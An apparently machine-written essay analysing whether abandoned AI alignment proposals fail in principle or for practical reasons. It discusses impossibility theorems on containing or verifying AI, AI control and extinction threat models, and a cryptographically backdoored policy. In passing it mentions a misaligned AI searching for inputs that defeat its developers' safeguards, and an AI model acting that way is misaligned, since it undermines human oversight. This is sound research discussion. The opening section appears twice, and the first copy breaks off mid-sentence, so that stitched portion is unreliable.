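# Did a Sidelined Alignment Idea Fail in Principle or for Practical Reasons?

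## What it means for an alignment idea to fail in principle or for practical reasons

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human intentions or values. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this over more than two decades, including inferring what people want from how they behave, designing machines that accept being switched off, and having one AI check another's work. They have stopped working on many of these ideas, often after a theorem, a single counterexample or one discouraging experiment.

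A *sidelined proposal* is an alignment idea that most researchers have stopped working on, whether or not anyone refuted it. In a hypothetical example, a lab builds a household robot that asks its owner before any step it cannot undo. The robot asks four hundred questions in an afternoon, the owner gives up, and the lab moves on. The proposal is now sidelined, but we can infer very little from that alone about whether the idea was any good.

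A *principled failure* follows from what the proposal is and what it aims to do, so more compute, better models or better tools would not remove it. Suppose a robot must obey every order from its two owners, and one orders it to keep the window open at noon while the other orders it to keep the window shut. No robot could obey both orders, however capable it was.

A *contingent failure* comes from a condition that can change, such as compute, model quality, tooling, evaluation or cost. The robot that asked four hundred questions may be an example. If it asked so often because its model could not tell a spilled glass of water from a shredded passport, a better model might ask only four. The ability to tell them apart would then be the *missing condition*, the specific resource or capability whose absence is supposed to explain the failure. The condition has to be specific because anyone can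 say "it would work with better AI" about any proposal, and nobody can check that claim.

Ideas are also neglected, and often treated as refuted, because nobody tested them properly or because they worked but were uncompetitive. If the lab had tested its robot in a flat where nothing could break, the robot would have had no reason to ask questions. It would have performed like an ordinary robot, and the write-up would have reported no benefit. In the second case, a robot that asks four sensible questions a day may take 50% longer to clean the kitchen, and buyers may prefer one that never asks. (Researchers sometimes call this kind of disadvantage an alignment tax.) Neither case shows that the idea fails at its job. A lack of buyers can end a proposal as thoroughly as a proof that it can't work, but regulation or cheaper chips can make an uncompetitive proposal viable. They can't rescue one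 that requires something impossible, such as a window being open and shut at the same time.

### Impossible for which goal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founding researchers, said that people use "impossible" to mean either that there is a mathematical proof from specified axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that." He said he had only ever used it in the second sense. *On Controllability of AI*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), quotes the remark and tries to prove impossibility in the first sense.

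Even a proof that an idea cannot meet a goal rules out only that goal, and arguments about alignment tend to confuse three goals. A perfect guarantee means the system never does the harm in question. A low failure rate means it does the harm less often than some stated figure. An improvement on current practice means only that it does less harm than whatever people use now. The robot that asks before acting will some day misjudge a step, so it fails the perfect guarantee, but it may still improve on current practice by ruining one carpet where its predecessor ruined ten.

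Researchers who collect impossibility results also distinguish failure in principle from failure for practical reasons. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed several dozen results and concluded that nobody can ever prove an AI system 100% safe, partly because deduction has limits and partly because AI systems sit in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows. They concluded that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, but left open how strong a guarantee is enough.

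Other writers conclude from the lack of a guarantee that alignment is impossible. A philosopher writing in Persuasion, for example, argues that infinitely many lessons fit any finite body of training data. An AI punished for bad behaviour may learn not to misbehave, or it may learn not to get caught, and infinitely many lessons still fit however many examples trainers add. The premise is correct, but it applies to everything learned from examples, including how a program tells cats from dogs. It rules out a perfect guarantee from training examples alone, but it doesn't rule out a low failure rate, which depends on the lessons systems tend to learn in practice.

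A failure rate means little without a number of uses beside it. If each use fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With one failure per million and a million uses, that comes to about 63 per cent; with one per billion it is about 0.1 per cent. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, relies on this effect when he answers the objection that approximate alignment is good enough. He adds that one failure can spread where systems copy themselves, and that competition may favour systems that drift away from alignment. I.e. failures may not be independent and *p* may not stay put, which seems to me-

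## What it means for an alignment idea to fail in principle or for practical reasons

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions or values. Over more than two decades, researchers have proposed many ways to do this, including methods for inferring what people want from how they behave, designs for machines that let people switch them off, and setups where one AI checks another's work. Researchers have stopped working on many of these ideas, often after a theorem, a single counterexample or one discouraging experiment.

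A *sidelined proposal* is an alignment idea that most researchers have stopped working on, whether or not anyone refuted it. In an invented example, a lab builds a household robot that asks its owner before taking any step it cannot undo. The robot asks four hundred questions in an afternoon, the owner gives up, and the lab moves on to something else. The proposal is now sidelined, but we can conclude very little from that alone about whether the idea was good.

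A *principled failure* follows from the proposal itself and its goal, so more compute, better models or better tools would not remove it. Suppose a robot must carry out every order from each of two owners, and one orders the window open at noon while the other orders it shut. No robot could obey both orders, however capable it was.

A *contingent failure* comes from a condition that can change, such as compute, model quality, tooling, evaluation or cost. The robot with the four hundred questions may be an example. If it asked so often because its model could not tell a spilled glass of water from a shredded passport, it might ask only four questions with a better model. The *missing condition* is the specific resource or capability whose absence is supposed to explain the failure, in this case the ability to tell those two apart. It has to be specific because anyone can excuse any proposal's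 failure by saying "it would work with better AI", and nobody can check that claim.

Ideas can also be neglected for two other reasons that are often mistaken for refutation. Sometimes nobody properly tested the idea. If the lab had tried its robot in a flat where nothing could break, the robot would have had no reason to ask anything, its record would have matched an ordinary robot's, and the write-up would have reported no benefit. In other cases the idea worked but was uncompetitive. A robot that asks four sensible questions a day may take half as long again to clean the kitchen, and buyers may prefer one that never asks. (Researchers sometimes call this kind of overhead an alignment tax.) Neither kind of idea has failed at its job, since one was never properly tested and the other worked. A lack of buyers can end a proposal as thoroughly as a proof that it is impossible, but regulation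 or cheaper chips can make a working idea more competitive. They can't rescue an idea that requires a contradiction, such as a window being open and shut at the same time.

### Impossible for which goal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founding researchers, once said he had seen the word "impossible" used in two ways, to mean either that there is a mathematical proof from specified axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that." He said he had only ever used it in the second sense. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) quotes this remark and tries to prove impossibility in the first sense.

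Even a proof that an idea fails applies only to the goal addressed in the proof, and arguments about alignment tend to confuse three goals. A perfect guarantee means the system never does the harm. A low failure rate means it does the harm less often than some stated figure. An improvement on current practice means it does less harm than whatever people use now. The robot that asks before acting will some day misjudge a step, so it fails the perfect guarantee. But it may still improve on current practice, for example by ruining one carpet where its predecessor ruined ten.

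Researchers who collect impossibility results also make this distinction. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed several dozen such results and concluded that nobody can ever prove an AI system 100% safe, partly because of the limits of deduction and partly because AI systems exist in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows. They also concluded that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, but left open how strong a guarantee is enough.

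The lack of a guarantee doesn't make alignment impossible, though other writers conclude that it does. A philosopher writing in Persuasion argues that alignment is impossible because infinitely many lessons fit any finite body of training data. An AI punished for bad behaviour may learn not to misbehave or may learn not to get caught, and further examples still leave infinitely many candidate lessons. The premise is correct, but it applies to all learning from examples, including training a program to tell cats from dogs. It rules out only a perfect guarantee from training examples alone. Whether training can produce a low failure rate depends on which lessons systems tend to learn in practice, which the argument doesn't address.

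How much a failure rate matters depends on the number of uses. If each use fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With one failure per million and a million uses, the chance is about 63 per cent; with one per billion, it is about 0.1 per cent. Großmann (2026) relies on this effect in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* to answer the objection that approximate alignment is good enough. He adds that a single failure can spread where systems copy themselves, and that competition may favour systems that drift away from alignment. If he is right, failures are not independent and *p* changes over time, which is a more serious problem than the number of uses. This is a reason to require a much smaller *p* and to keep measuring it, but it does not prove that no system can achieve a *p* that small.

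### Every system, some system, the typical system

A lot of confusion about negative results comes from the order of "for every" and "there exists". When the subject is methods for checking whether an AI system is safe, "For every method there exists a system on which it fails" is a fairly modest claim, because another method might cover each method's blind spot. "There exists a system on which every method fails" is stronger. "Every method fails on every system" is stronger still, and it is false, since people can verify a simple program for noughts and crosses down to its source code, as Yampolskiy himself grants. Readers often mistake a proof of the first claim for a proof of the third.

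Universal claims are also easier to refute than to establish. A single failing system refutes the claim that a method works for every system. Showing that no method could ever align any AI would mean covering every design that anyone will ever think of. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky compared this claim to older claims that heavier-than-air flight, nuclear energy and trips to the Moon were impossible.

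A *worst-case result* holds for at least one possible input or system, but need not hold for typical ones. For example, quicksort, a standard procedure for sorting lists, takes on the order of *n*² steps on an unlucky arrangement of *n* items, but about *n* log *n* on a typical one. For a million items, that is roughly a trillion steps compared with twenty million. Programmers still use quicksort because unlucky arrangements are rare.

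*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that the reassuring example of quicksort, whose worst case is rare in practice, does not carry over to advanced AI. A highly capable system whose objectives conflict with human values will search for edge cases, so rare failures stop being rare, and a single one could be catastrophic. This is a good argument about safeguards around a system that is already misaligned, but it has less force against proposals that aim to stop bad objectives from forming. It also applies better to inputs than to systems, because a hostile AI can search for inputs that defeat its developers' safeguards, while a theorem about some conceivable system may concern one that nobody would build. Großmann similarly concedes that the complexity results he cites are worst-case and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. He defends the worst case as the right standard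 for anyone who wants a general guarantee. That seems fair, and it again makes the choice of standard depend on the goal.

### A contingent failure can still be fatal

The fact that an idea failed for practical reasons is not in itself good news. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, will kill everyone. Yet he says near the start that he is not claiming any of the difficulties are impossible to solve in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work.

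His comparison comes from machine learning. For decades most neural networks passed their signals through sigmoids, S-shaped functions that transmit the training signal badly through many layers. The replacement that later became popular, the ReLU, is max(*x*, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In this case the missing condition fits on one line, but the field still took decades to find, validate and adopt it.

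Yudkowsky thinks the lethal problem is the lack of time and retries. Engineers usually find solutions that work by failing many times, but a serious failure with a system able to kill everyone would leave no one to try again. The leading developer cannot simply wait, either, because Yudkowsky expects about five others to have the same destructive capability two years later. He does not ask for provable alignment or exact human values, and would accept a powerful, useful AGI with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He expects current techniques to fall short of even this standard, for reasons that a century of unlimited retries might remove.

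If the schedule is anything like that, calling a failure "contingent" is much less reassuring than it sounds. A missing condition doesn't help if it arrives ten years after the dangerous system, so it matters when the condition will arrive as well as whether it can. But the schedule is disputed. A Lawfare essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, lists how hard alignment is and how events will unfold before the first superhuman AI among the questions they have not settled.

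### The view that control is unsolvable

Yampolskiy holds the stronger position, that the control problem has no solution. He defines the problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. His 2020 paper considers the hardest variant, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and leaves average and easy cases for future work. He accepts that people can build safer AI, but says partial safety does not exist for existential risks. Since he thinks AI can never be 100% safe, he concludes that the problem is unsolvable.

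The proof is narrower than the conclusion. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that it concerns *explicit control*, in which the machine takes each order literally and acts on it, and that it depends on self-referential paradoxes, the simplest being an order to disobey. They note that the same proof applies to control over a human being, and even to a person's control over himself. Yet most people manage tolerable self-control. They call for more research on AI that applies common sense to orders, infers what the speaker meant, or decides what would be best for the speaker in the long run.

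Yampolskiy had not softened his position by September 2026, when he told the interview programme The Great Simplification (2026) that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine", one that never fails however much the AI improves itself and whoever attacks it. He compared this to perpetual motion. He thinks present measures, such as limits on access to hardware, make AI safer and gain time, and he wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence.

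*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his argument into premises of different kinds. One premise, that perpetual motion is impossible, is a law of physics and covers every machine of every design. Another, that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely, is an observation about the past. The argument depends mostly on a third premise, that permanent safety amounts to zero bugs for a hundred years or more. This looks too strong, because most bugs kill nobody and safety requires only that there be no lethal ones.

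The analogy is stronger over long time spans, because any fixed rate of fatal failure, however small, eventually leads to a failure. But the rate need not be fixed. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first decade and halved in every decade after that, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. Yampolskiy expects the risk to rise as AI becomes more capable, and he may be right, but that is a forecast that no theorem proves.

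The essay *The Control Problem* (2023), which credits its technical argument to Forrest Landry, goes further and disputes even the low failure rate. It claims that nobody can establish any sound statistical bound on the chance that AGI eventually kills all humans, and that this chance approaches certainty over the long term. It argues that to control its effects on the world, an AGI must detect and model them, simulate what follows, compare the outcome with its values and correct it, and that it loses track of some effects at each step. Selection then favours the untracked effects that help machine parts persist and multiply. Machines need conditions that people cannot survive (melting silicon dioxide for chips takes more than 1,400 °C), so over decades to centuries the environment would shift away from what human bodies require.

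If that reasoning held, every proposal for aligning a self-sufficient AGI would fail in principle. However, the essay leaves out the formal argument. The first commenter asked why the outcome was logically necessary, since machines could use the rest of the solar system and evolution has produced symbiosis before. The author replied that the objection treats machines as planners, while the selection works on effects that nobody planned. That is a fair answer about motives, but it does not show that the outcome is unavoidable, and the commenter still seems right to call the argument a plausible scenario.

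A proof of either general claim would settle the question for every such proposal. Without one, each proposal has to be judged separately, using several kinds of evidence. Some are impossibility theorems, which prove that nothing can reach a stated goal under stated assumptions. Others are worst-case counterexamples, in which a critic describes a situation where the proposal would fail, without evidence that the situation is likely or has ever occurred. Researchers have also run trials with human participants, experimented on language models, and built toy environments (small artificial tasks that isolate one behaviour, such as a board of squares for a simulated agent).

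## What an impossibility theorem rules out: the case of proving an AI safe

An impossibility theorem can look like the most final kind of evidence against a proposal without settling the question. Physicists call such results no-go theorems and have dealt with them for longer than AI researchers have. More than once, they avoided working on something because of a theorem, and it later turned out to be possible.

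Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, explains how this happens. In his analysis, a no-go theorem is a contradiction between a goal and several other things that people had taken for granted:

- physical assumptions, such as the conservation of energy;
- the mathematical structures that represent those assumptions;
- a framework for the derivation, which may be pure mathematics, a particular theory or a simplified model;
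- sometimes background facts, which play no part in the derivation but which nobody is willing to give up.

The only logical requirement is to give up the goal or at least one item on this list. People usually give up the goal, because nobody has reached it yet and the items on the list look like established science.

Suppose a family wants to reach the coast by noon. They plan to leave at ten, the coast is 300 kilometres away and the speed limit is 100 kilometres an hour, so their daughter proves that they can't arrive before one o'clock. Her arithmetic is right, but they could still arrive by noon if they left at eight or took a train that goes 200 kilometres an hour. She never considered the train because everyone had assumed they would drive.

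### The theorem that supersymmetry got round

In the 1960s, particle physicists wanted to merge two kinds of symmetry. A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics the same. External symmetries act on space and time, for example by moving a whole experiment ten metres to the left. Internal symmetries act on other properties of particles, for example by swapping protons and neutrons, which the strong nuclear force affects in the same way. Physicists could always include both kinds separately in one theory, but they hoped to mix them. A mixture might have explained why protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass and put particles with different spins into one family.

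Their attempts failed, and proofs of impossibility followed. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five conditions, that the spacetime and internal symmetries of particle scattering can only be combined if they remain independent of each other. They called one condition "both technical and ugly" and hoped that someone would weaken it. Dardashti describes their theorem as the final blow to the research programme.

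Coleman and Mandula's list left out the assumption that physicists later dropped, which was that the symmetries form a Lie algebra. In a Lie algebra, the standard tool for representing symmetries, two operations *A* and *B* are related through *AB* − *BA*. Between 1971 and 1974, three groups used a more general structure, a graded Lie algebra, which also allows relations through *AB* + *BA*. With this structure the symmetries did mix, and physicists now call the result supersymmetry. None of the groups was trying to get round the theorem, and their first papers didn't mention it. Mathematicians had introduced graded Lie algebras in the mid-1950s, about ten years before the theorem was published.

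John von Neumann's proof about quantum mechanics lasted longer. In 1932 he claimed to have shown that nobody could complete the theory by adding hidden variables, which are facts about particles that standard quantum mechanics leaves out. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that he had assumed something equivalent to his conclusion. In 1963, two physicists who did not know of her objection still called the proof decisive. Three years later, John Bell showed that it did not support von Neumann's informal claim.

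Dardashti concludes that a no-go theorem is best understood at first as a "go theorem", a guide to which assumptions to try dropping. This may be too optimistic as a general rule, since his examples are mostly theorems that physicists found ways around. Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, share much of his view but accept that some theorems hold up. They note that most experts think a later theorem by Bell undercuts the search for *local* hidden variables, which allow no faster-than-light influence.

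Freeborn and colleagues prefer Kenneth Arrow's theorem as a model. Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking meets a short list of fairness conditions. In the 1990s, the US Forest Service had to plan land use around a proposed oil and gas lease with the people affected, which meant combining their rankings. One of Arrow's conditions is that people may rank the options in any order. But the land-use plans had a natural order, and if people's preferences follow such an order, a majority vote among an odd number of voters produces a consistent winner. Freeborn and colleagues compare the theorem's assumptions to the dials of a combination lock, where the theorem shows only that one combination fails to open it.

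Dardashti also points out that ruling out a goal does not rule out the weaker goals it implies, so a low failure rate may still be possible even if perfect safety is proven impossible.

### Impossibility results about AI

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the impossibility results relevant to AI into five categories:

- *Deduction*: limits on what anyone can prove or compute, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems.
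- *Indistinguishability*: different causes produce the same data, so nobody can tell from the data which cause was at work.
- *Induction*: many rules fit any finite experience.
- *Trade-offs*: no option is best in every respect, as in Arrow's theorem.
- *Intractability*: a solution exists, but finding it takes more time or memory than anyone has.

More data helps with induction but never brings certainty. It doesn't help with indistinguishability if the data lacks the information needed to tell the cases apart. Faster computers often help only a little with intractability, and not at all with problems that no computer can solve.

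The survey also found that some theorems are too specific to be of much use or carry implicit assumptions that limit their application. Its table of results includes several such warnings. One theorem about regulating a system holds under perfect information and infinite speed. Proofs that AI is unexplainable require an explanation to amount to a proof. The table lists the result that AI is uncontrollable, by Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the survey, as a non-rigorous proof "under degenerate conditions".

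Some theorems in physics can be avoided by finding an exotic algebra, but nobody expects to get around Turing's results about computation that way. If a theorem about computation fails to apply to a real AI system, it will be because the system, or the question developers need answered, does not match the theorem's assumptions.

### Why no program can check every program for harm

*Rice's theorem* is the most general of these results. It concerns properties of what a program does, such as never printing the word *yes*, rather than how it is written, such as having fewer than a thousand lines. According to the theorem, if a property of this kind is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

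The theorem builds on Alan Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever finish. Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every program and input. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the halting problem to argue that nobody can build a perfect harm checker. The proof is short:

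1. Suppose a checker exists that takes any program and input and always correctly decides whether running them would harm people.
2. Pick any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off so that this step can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful step only if *T* finishes. So it harms people if *T* halts on *I*, and otherwise it doesn't.
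4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore also settles whether *T* halts on *I*. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no such checker exists.

Containment fails for the same reason. A guard that blocks every harmful program and lets every harmless one run would need the checker.

The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* presented a broader claim to the public, that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, replied that the argument does not rule out practical work on the foundations of safety in future AI systems.

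CSER seems right, and Dardashti's method shows why. The theorem rules out one goal, a checker that handles every program, always answers, and is never wrong. Developers can give up the requirement that it always answers. A cautious checker may reply "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and its operators can block everything it does not call safe, so no unsafe program gets through. Rice's theorem implies that they will block some harmless programs, but it does not limit how many. The loss of usefulness could therefore be small or ruinous, depending on the programs.

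Developers can also drop the requirement to handle every program. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence will contain a program that includes every program a universal computer can run, with inputs potentially as complex as the state of the world. The assumption has some basis, since an AI agent with access to an ordinary computer can write and run any program that fits on it. But its developers decide whether it gets that access and whether its programs must first pass a cautious checker.

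### Building from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem but reject the pessimistic reading of it. They prove again that no procedure can decide whether an AI is aligned, but stress that this result applies to arbitrary AIs. Engineers can choose how to build a system, rather than pick a program at random and then check whether it's safe. If they start with a few components that they have proved to have some property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, they can build an unlimited number of systems with that property.

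Their simplest example is running time. A single layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops, so a finite stack of layers also stops. That guarantee is lost if the network runs in a loop, as in an agent that keeps acting until its output signals that it has finished. A counter that forces a stop after a set number of steps restores the guarantee.

They also describe a filter. Suppose a judge function can decide whether any output is acceptable for a given input. The system runs the model, applies the judge to the result, and replaces any rejected output with a harmless default reply. This guarantees that every output is acceptable, whatever the model does internally, as long as the model always produces an output. The filter requires extra computation and makes some replies useless.

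Melo and colleagues go too far in claiming that an autonomous system's alignment and other non-trivial properties become decidable if the system is sure to halt. A counterexample is a program that takes a number *n*, runs some other program for *n* steps, and misbehaves only if that program has finished by then. It halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever misbehaves requires deciding whether the other program ever finishes, which is the halting problem. Their claim does hold when there are only finitely many possible inputs, as for the fixed-size networks they discuss.

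A more practical limit is that combining components can destroy some of their properties. Two components that always halt will also halt when run one after the other, but two that each give harmless answers may not be harmless together, because someone can ask one for half of a dangerous recipe and the other for the rest. Großmann cites work on language models in which individually safe responses combine to reveal harmful information, and he argues more generally that aligned components do not necessarily make an aligned system. The approach of Melo and colleagues therefore works best for properties such as running time, memory use or a fixed list of permitted actions. For "does no harm", it depends on a good judge function, and they say that defining one is the main difficulty.

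### Finite, but far too many to check

Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem does not apply to them. Take a deterministic language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write), inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens and a fixed limit on the length of its answers. The number of possible inputs is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699.

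If developers have a test for whether each answer is acceptable, the question "does this model ever give an unacceptable answer?" is decidable, because they can run the model on every input and test each answer. A computer that made a billion billion checks a second would need about 10^4,673 years. Even with one such computer for each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, the checks would take more than 10^4,593 years.

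Testing all 10^4,699 inputs one by one might as well be impossible in principle, though no undecidability theorem is involved. A computer a thousand times faster would only reduce the exponent of the running time by 3. But people rarely prove things by checking every case. Melo and colleagues mention a network that outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat. If the program's last step clips the output to between 0 and 1, the output stays in that range for every possible picture, and anyone can verify this by reading one line of code. Likewise, if the language model's final step can only choose from a list of approved words, checking that step is enough to show that the model outputs only approved words for every input.

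So it matters how hard it is to find short proofs of the properties that people care about. Großmann has collected discouraging results for restricted systems. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that anyone can quickly confirm a suitable example, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. For a simplified kind of transformer, the architecture behind language models, verifying simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. No future algorithm can change that, whereas the difficulty of NP-complete problems is a conjecture, although nearly all computer scientists believe it.

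Similar results apply to filters that read prompts. Großmann reports that in 2026 Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from benign ones. He also cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that a finite number of observations cannot in general certify an alignment property when the range of possible inputs is unbounded.

Großmann's caveat about the worst case applies to all of these results. Katz and colleagues, whom he cites for the result about ReLU networks, also developed Reluplex, an algorithm that has shown promise in verifying such networks on specific, bounded problems. A developer needs a proof for only one network and can choose a network that makes the proof easier. But there is no sign yet that this freedom is enough to prove a property as broad as "never helps anyone build a weapon" for a large language model.

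### Testing the strongest claims

The preprint *The Alignment Trap* makes much stronger claims than these results. It presents five "pillars of impossibility" and calls its case airtight. If its theorems held as stated, most proposals for aligning machine-learning systems would fail in principle, so each theorem is worth checking.

The most striking claim in *The Alignment Trap* is geometric. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, so each possible network is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. *The Alignment Trap* claims that the safe networks have *measure zero* in this space, which means they take up no volume, just as a line drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. If so, a network chosen at random would have no chance of being safe.

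The proof's conclusion that the safe set has measure zero contradicts its premises. The proof gives each network a safety margin, assumes that the margin changes continuously with the parameters, and counts a network as safe if its margin is at least ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and some network has a margin of 0.5. By continuity, every network close enough to it also has a margin above 0.1 and is therefore safe. These networks fill a small ball in parameter space, which has positive volume. So if even one network has a margin above ε, the safe set does not have measure zero.

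The preprint extends the result to systems that may fail at some small rate, but this extension contains a separate mistake. The argument assumes that every system meeting a loose standard also meets a stricter one, which is like assuming that everyone who can jump one metre can jump two. In fact, the systems that meet the stricter standard are a subset of those that meet the loose one.

The experiment in Yao's preprint also points against the theorem. Yao sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 0.01. If the safe set had measure zero, the expected number would have been zero. Safe policies were rare, at about one in 269, but a developer could find one quickly by random sampling.

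Even if safe networks did have measure zero, training could still reach them. Suppose a program has to learn the number *w* in the rule *y* = *wx* from examples that all fit *w* = 3. The number 3 has measure zero on the number line, so a random guess has no chance of hitting it exactly. But a training method that starts at 0 and halves the remaining distance at each step gets within 0.001 of it after 12 steps. Training uses the error to set the direction of each step, so it isn't a random search. It may never land exactly on the target, but getting close is enough if the goal is a low failure rate.

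The preprint also argues that training misses the safe networks because a typical curve misses a thin enough set. This is true of curves drawn without regard to the set, but it need not be true of curves that head for it. To reach its conclusion, the preprint adopts as an axiom that almost every training path that starts outside the safe set never enters it. With a random starting point, that axiom is the same claim as the conclusion.

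The preprint also argues that safe behaviours are rare. Four yes-or-no inputs give 16 situations, and there are 65,536 possible behaviours, meaning ways of answering yes or no across all 16. The preprint assumes that exactly one of these behaviours is safe, so the safe fraction is 1 in 65,536, and it shrinks extremely fast as the number of inputs grows. But usually either answer is safe in most situations. If "yes" is dangerous in only one of the 16 situations, half of all the behaviours are safe.

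The result on verification is more convincing, and it is legitimate as a worst-case result about perfect safety. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that acts safely in exactly the cases where the formula is true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true in every case. Checking this is a standard hard problem (coNP-complete), though a single counterexample is enough to show that the formula is not always true.

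The preprint then says that the result also covers realistic standards, such as one failure per billion uses, for any sufficiently complex system, but the mathematics implies the opposite. With *m* bits of input, the proof works only for failure rates below 2^−*m*, which means less than one failure across all possible inputs. This limit is already below one in a billion at 30 bits, and two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry more than 30 bits. For the language model with 1,000-token inputs, the limit is 10^−4,699. A standard of one in a billion therefore falls further outside the theorem as systems become more complex.

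Developers can measure whether a system's failure rate meets a realistic standard. If about three billion randomly chosen uses produce no failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a billion. The test inputs must resemble those in real use, which is a serious limitation when an attacker, or the system itself, searches for unusual inputs. Even a rate of one in a billion may be too high if each failure is a catastrophe. According to the preprint, a system making 1,000 decisions a second at that rate would fail about every 11.6 days.

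In another theorem, Yao builds a policy with a secret backdoor, hidden by a cryptographic key, and claims that finding its dangerous inputs would require breaking the cryptography. But the policy misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it 99.9 per cent of the time. A careful version of the theorem could use a backdoor that opens on one secret input, which would be much harder to find by testing. That version would concern systems that someone had deliberately sabotaged.

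The preprint offers only short verbal sketches to support its claims that safety rules contain too much information for any network to store and that training for capability works against safety. These difficulties may be real, but the preprint does not prove them. That leaves the familiar conclusion that nobody can efficiently verify perfect safety for every system.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed the most ambitious plan for proof-based safety, called "guaranteed safe AI". As Großmann describes it, the plan combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier to produce a quantitative guarantee. The goal is therefore weaker than perfect safety, and the undecidability theorems don't rule it out.

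For a robot that cooks for a family, the world model describes how heat spreads, how pans tip and where the children usually stand. The specification might require that the chance of a burn stay below one in a million per meal. The verifier has to show that the robot's program meets this requirement if the world behaves as the model describes.

Any of the three parts can fail, and making proofs easier to write helps with only one of them. Formal proofs used to require a lot of expert labour. In 2025 and 2026 AI systems became much better at writing them, which may remove much of that labour. The developers do not need to trust the AI that writes a proof, since a small and well-understood program can check each step. To the extent that the labour of writing proofs held the approach back, it failed for a practical reason that may be disappearing.

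However, if the standard conjecture that NP and coNP differ is true, some safe systems have no short proof of their safety, so even a brilliant AI mathematician couldn't find one. The remedy is to design systems that do have short proofs, as Melo and colleagues recommend, and AI may help with this too. It is much less clear that anyone can do this for systems as capable as today's large neural networks, whose builders train them for performance without considering how easy they are to verify.

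A proof checker also doesn't test whether the assumptions are true. Yao reported that a formal verification of the main theorems of *The Alignment Trap*, in the proof language Lean, was still in progress. A checker would have rejected the step that gets the strict and loose standards the wrong way round, but it would have accepted the axiom that training paths never enter the safe set, because it takes axioms as given.

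The world model is an assumption of this kind, and its errors can swamp the guarantee. The overall risk is at most

P(harm if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong).

Suppose the verifier proves a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The developers can then promise only that the risk is no more than about one in a thousand. Lowering the proven risk to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. In the cooking robot example, the developers would do more good by finding out that the model had left out the cat.

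Some models will be wrong about things that nobody could have known. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a pharmaceutical company improve a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone can tell. A new pathogen later turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, and the same knowledge becomes dangerous. A safety proof written before that discovery could have been flawless and still have missed the danger.

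Writing the specification may be harder still. "No harm" is harder to write down than "no burns". Großmann argues that people disagree about what AI should aim at, that what they want is hard to find out, and that their values change over time, partly because of the AI systems around them. He also describes a model, forbidden to attack software, that writes a secure chat program. It recognises an undiscovered flaw in a widely used library and works around it, as it should, but the workaround shows an attentive reader where the flaw is. The people who specify harmless behaviour would find it hard to decide in advance whether to allow this, and they can't use a verifier to decide.

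How promising guaranteed safe AI looks therefore depends on the task. For a program that must never read outside its own memory, the specification takes one sentence and only the computer has to be modeled. Most of the difficulty lies in the proof, and it should shrink as AI systems get better at writing proofs. For an AI that acts freely among people, most of the difficulty lies in defining harm and predicting consequences. No theorem discussed here rules out doing both well enough for a useful guarantee, but making proofs easier to write will not accomplish either. Researchers have long hoped to avoid writing the specification by hand by having AI systems infer what people value from how they behave, but a different impossibility theorem applies to that approach.

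## Theorems about inferring human values from behaviour

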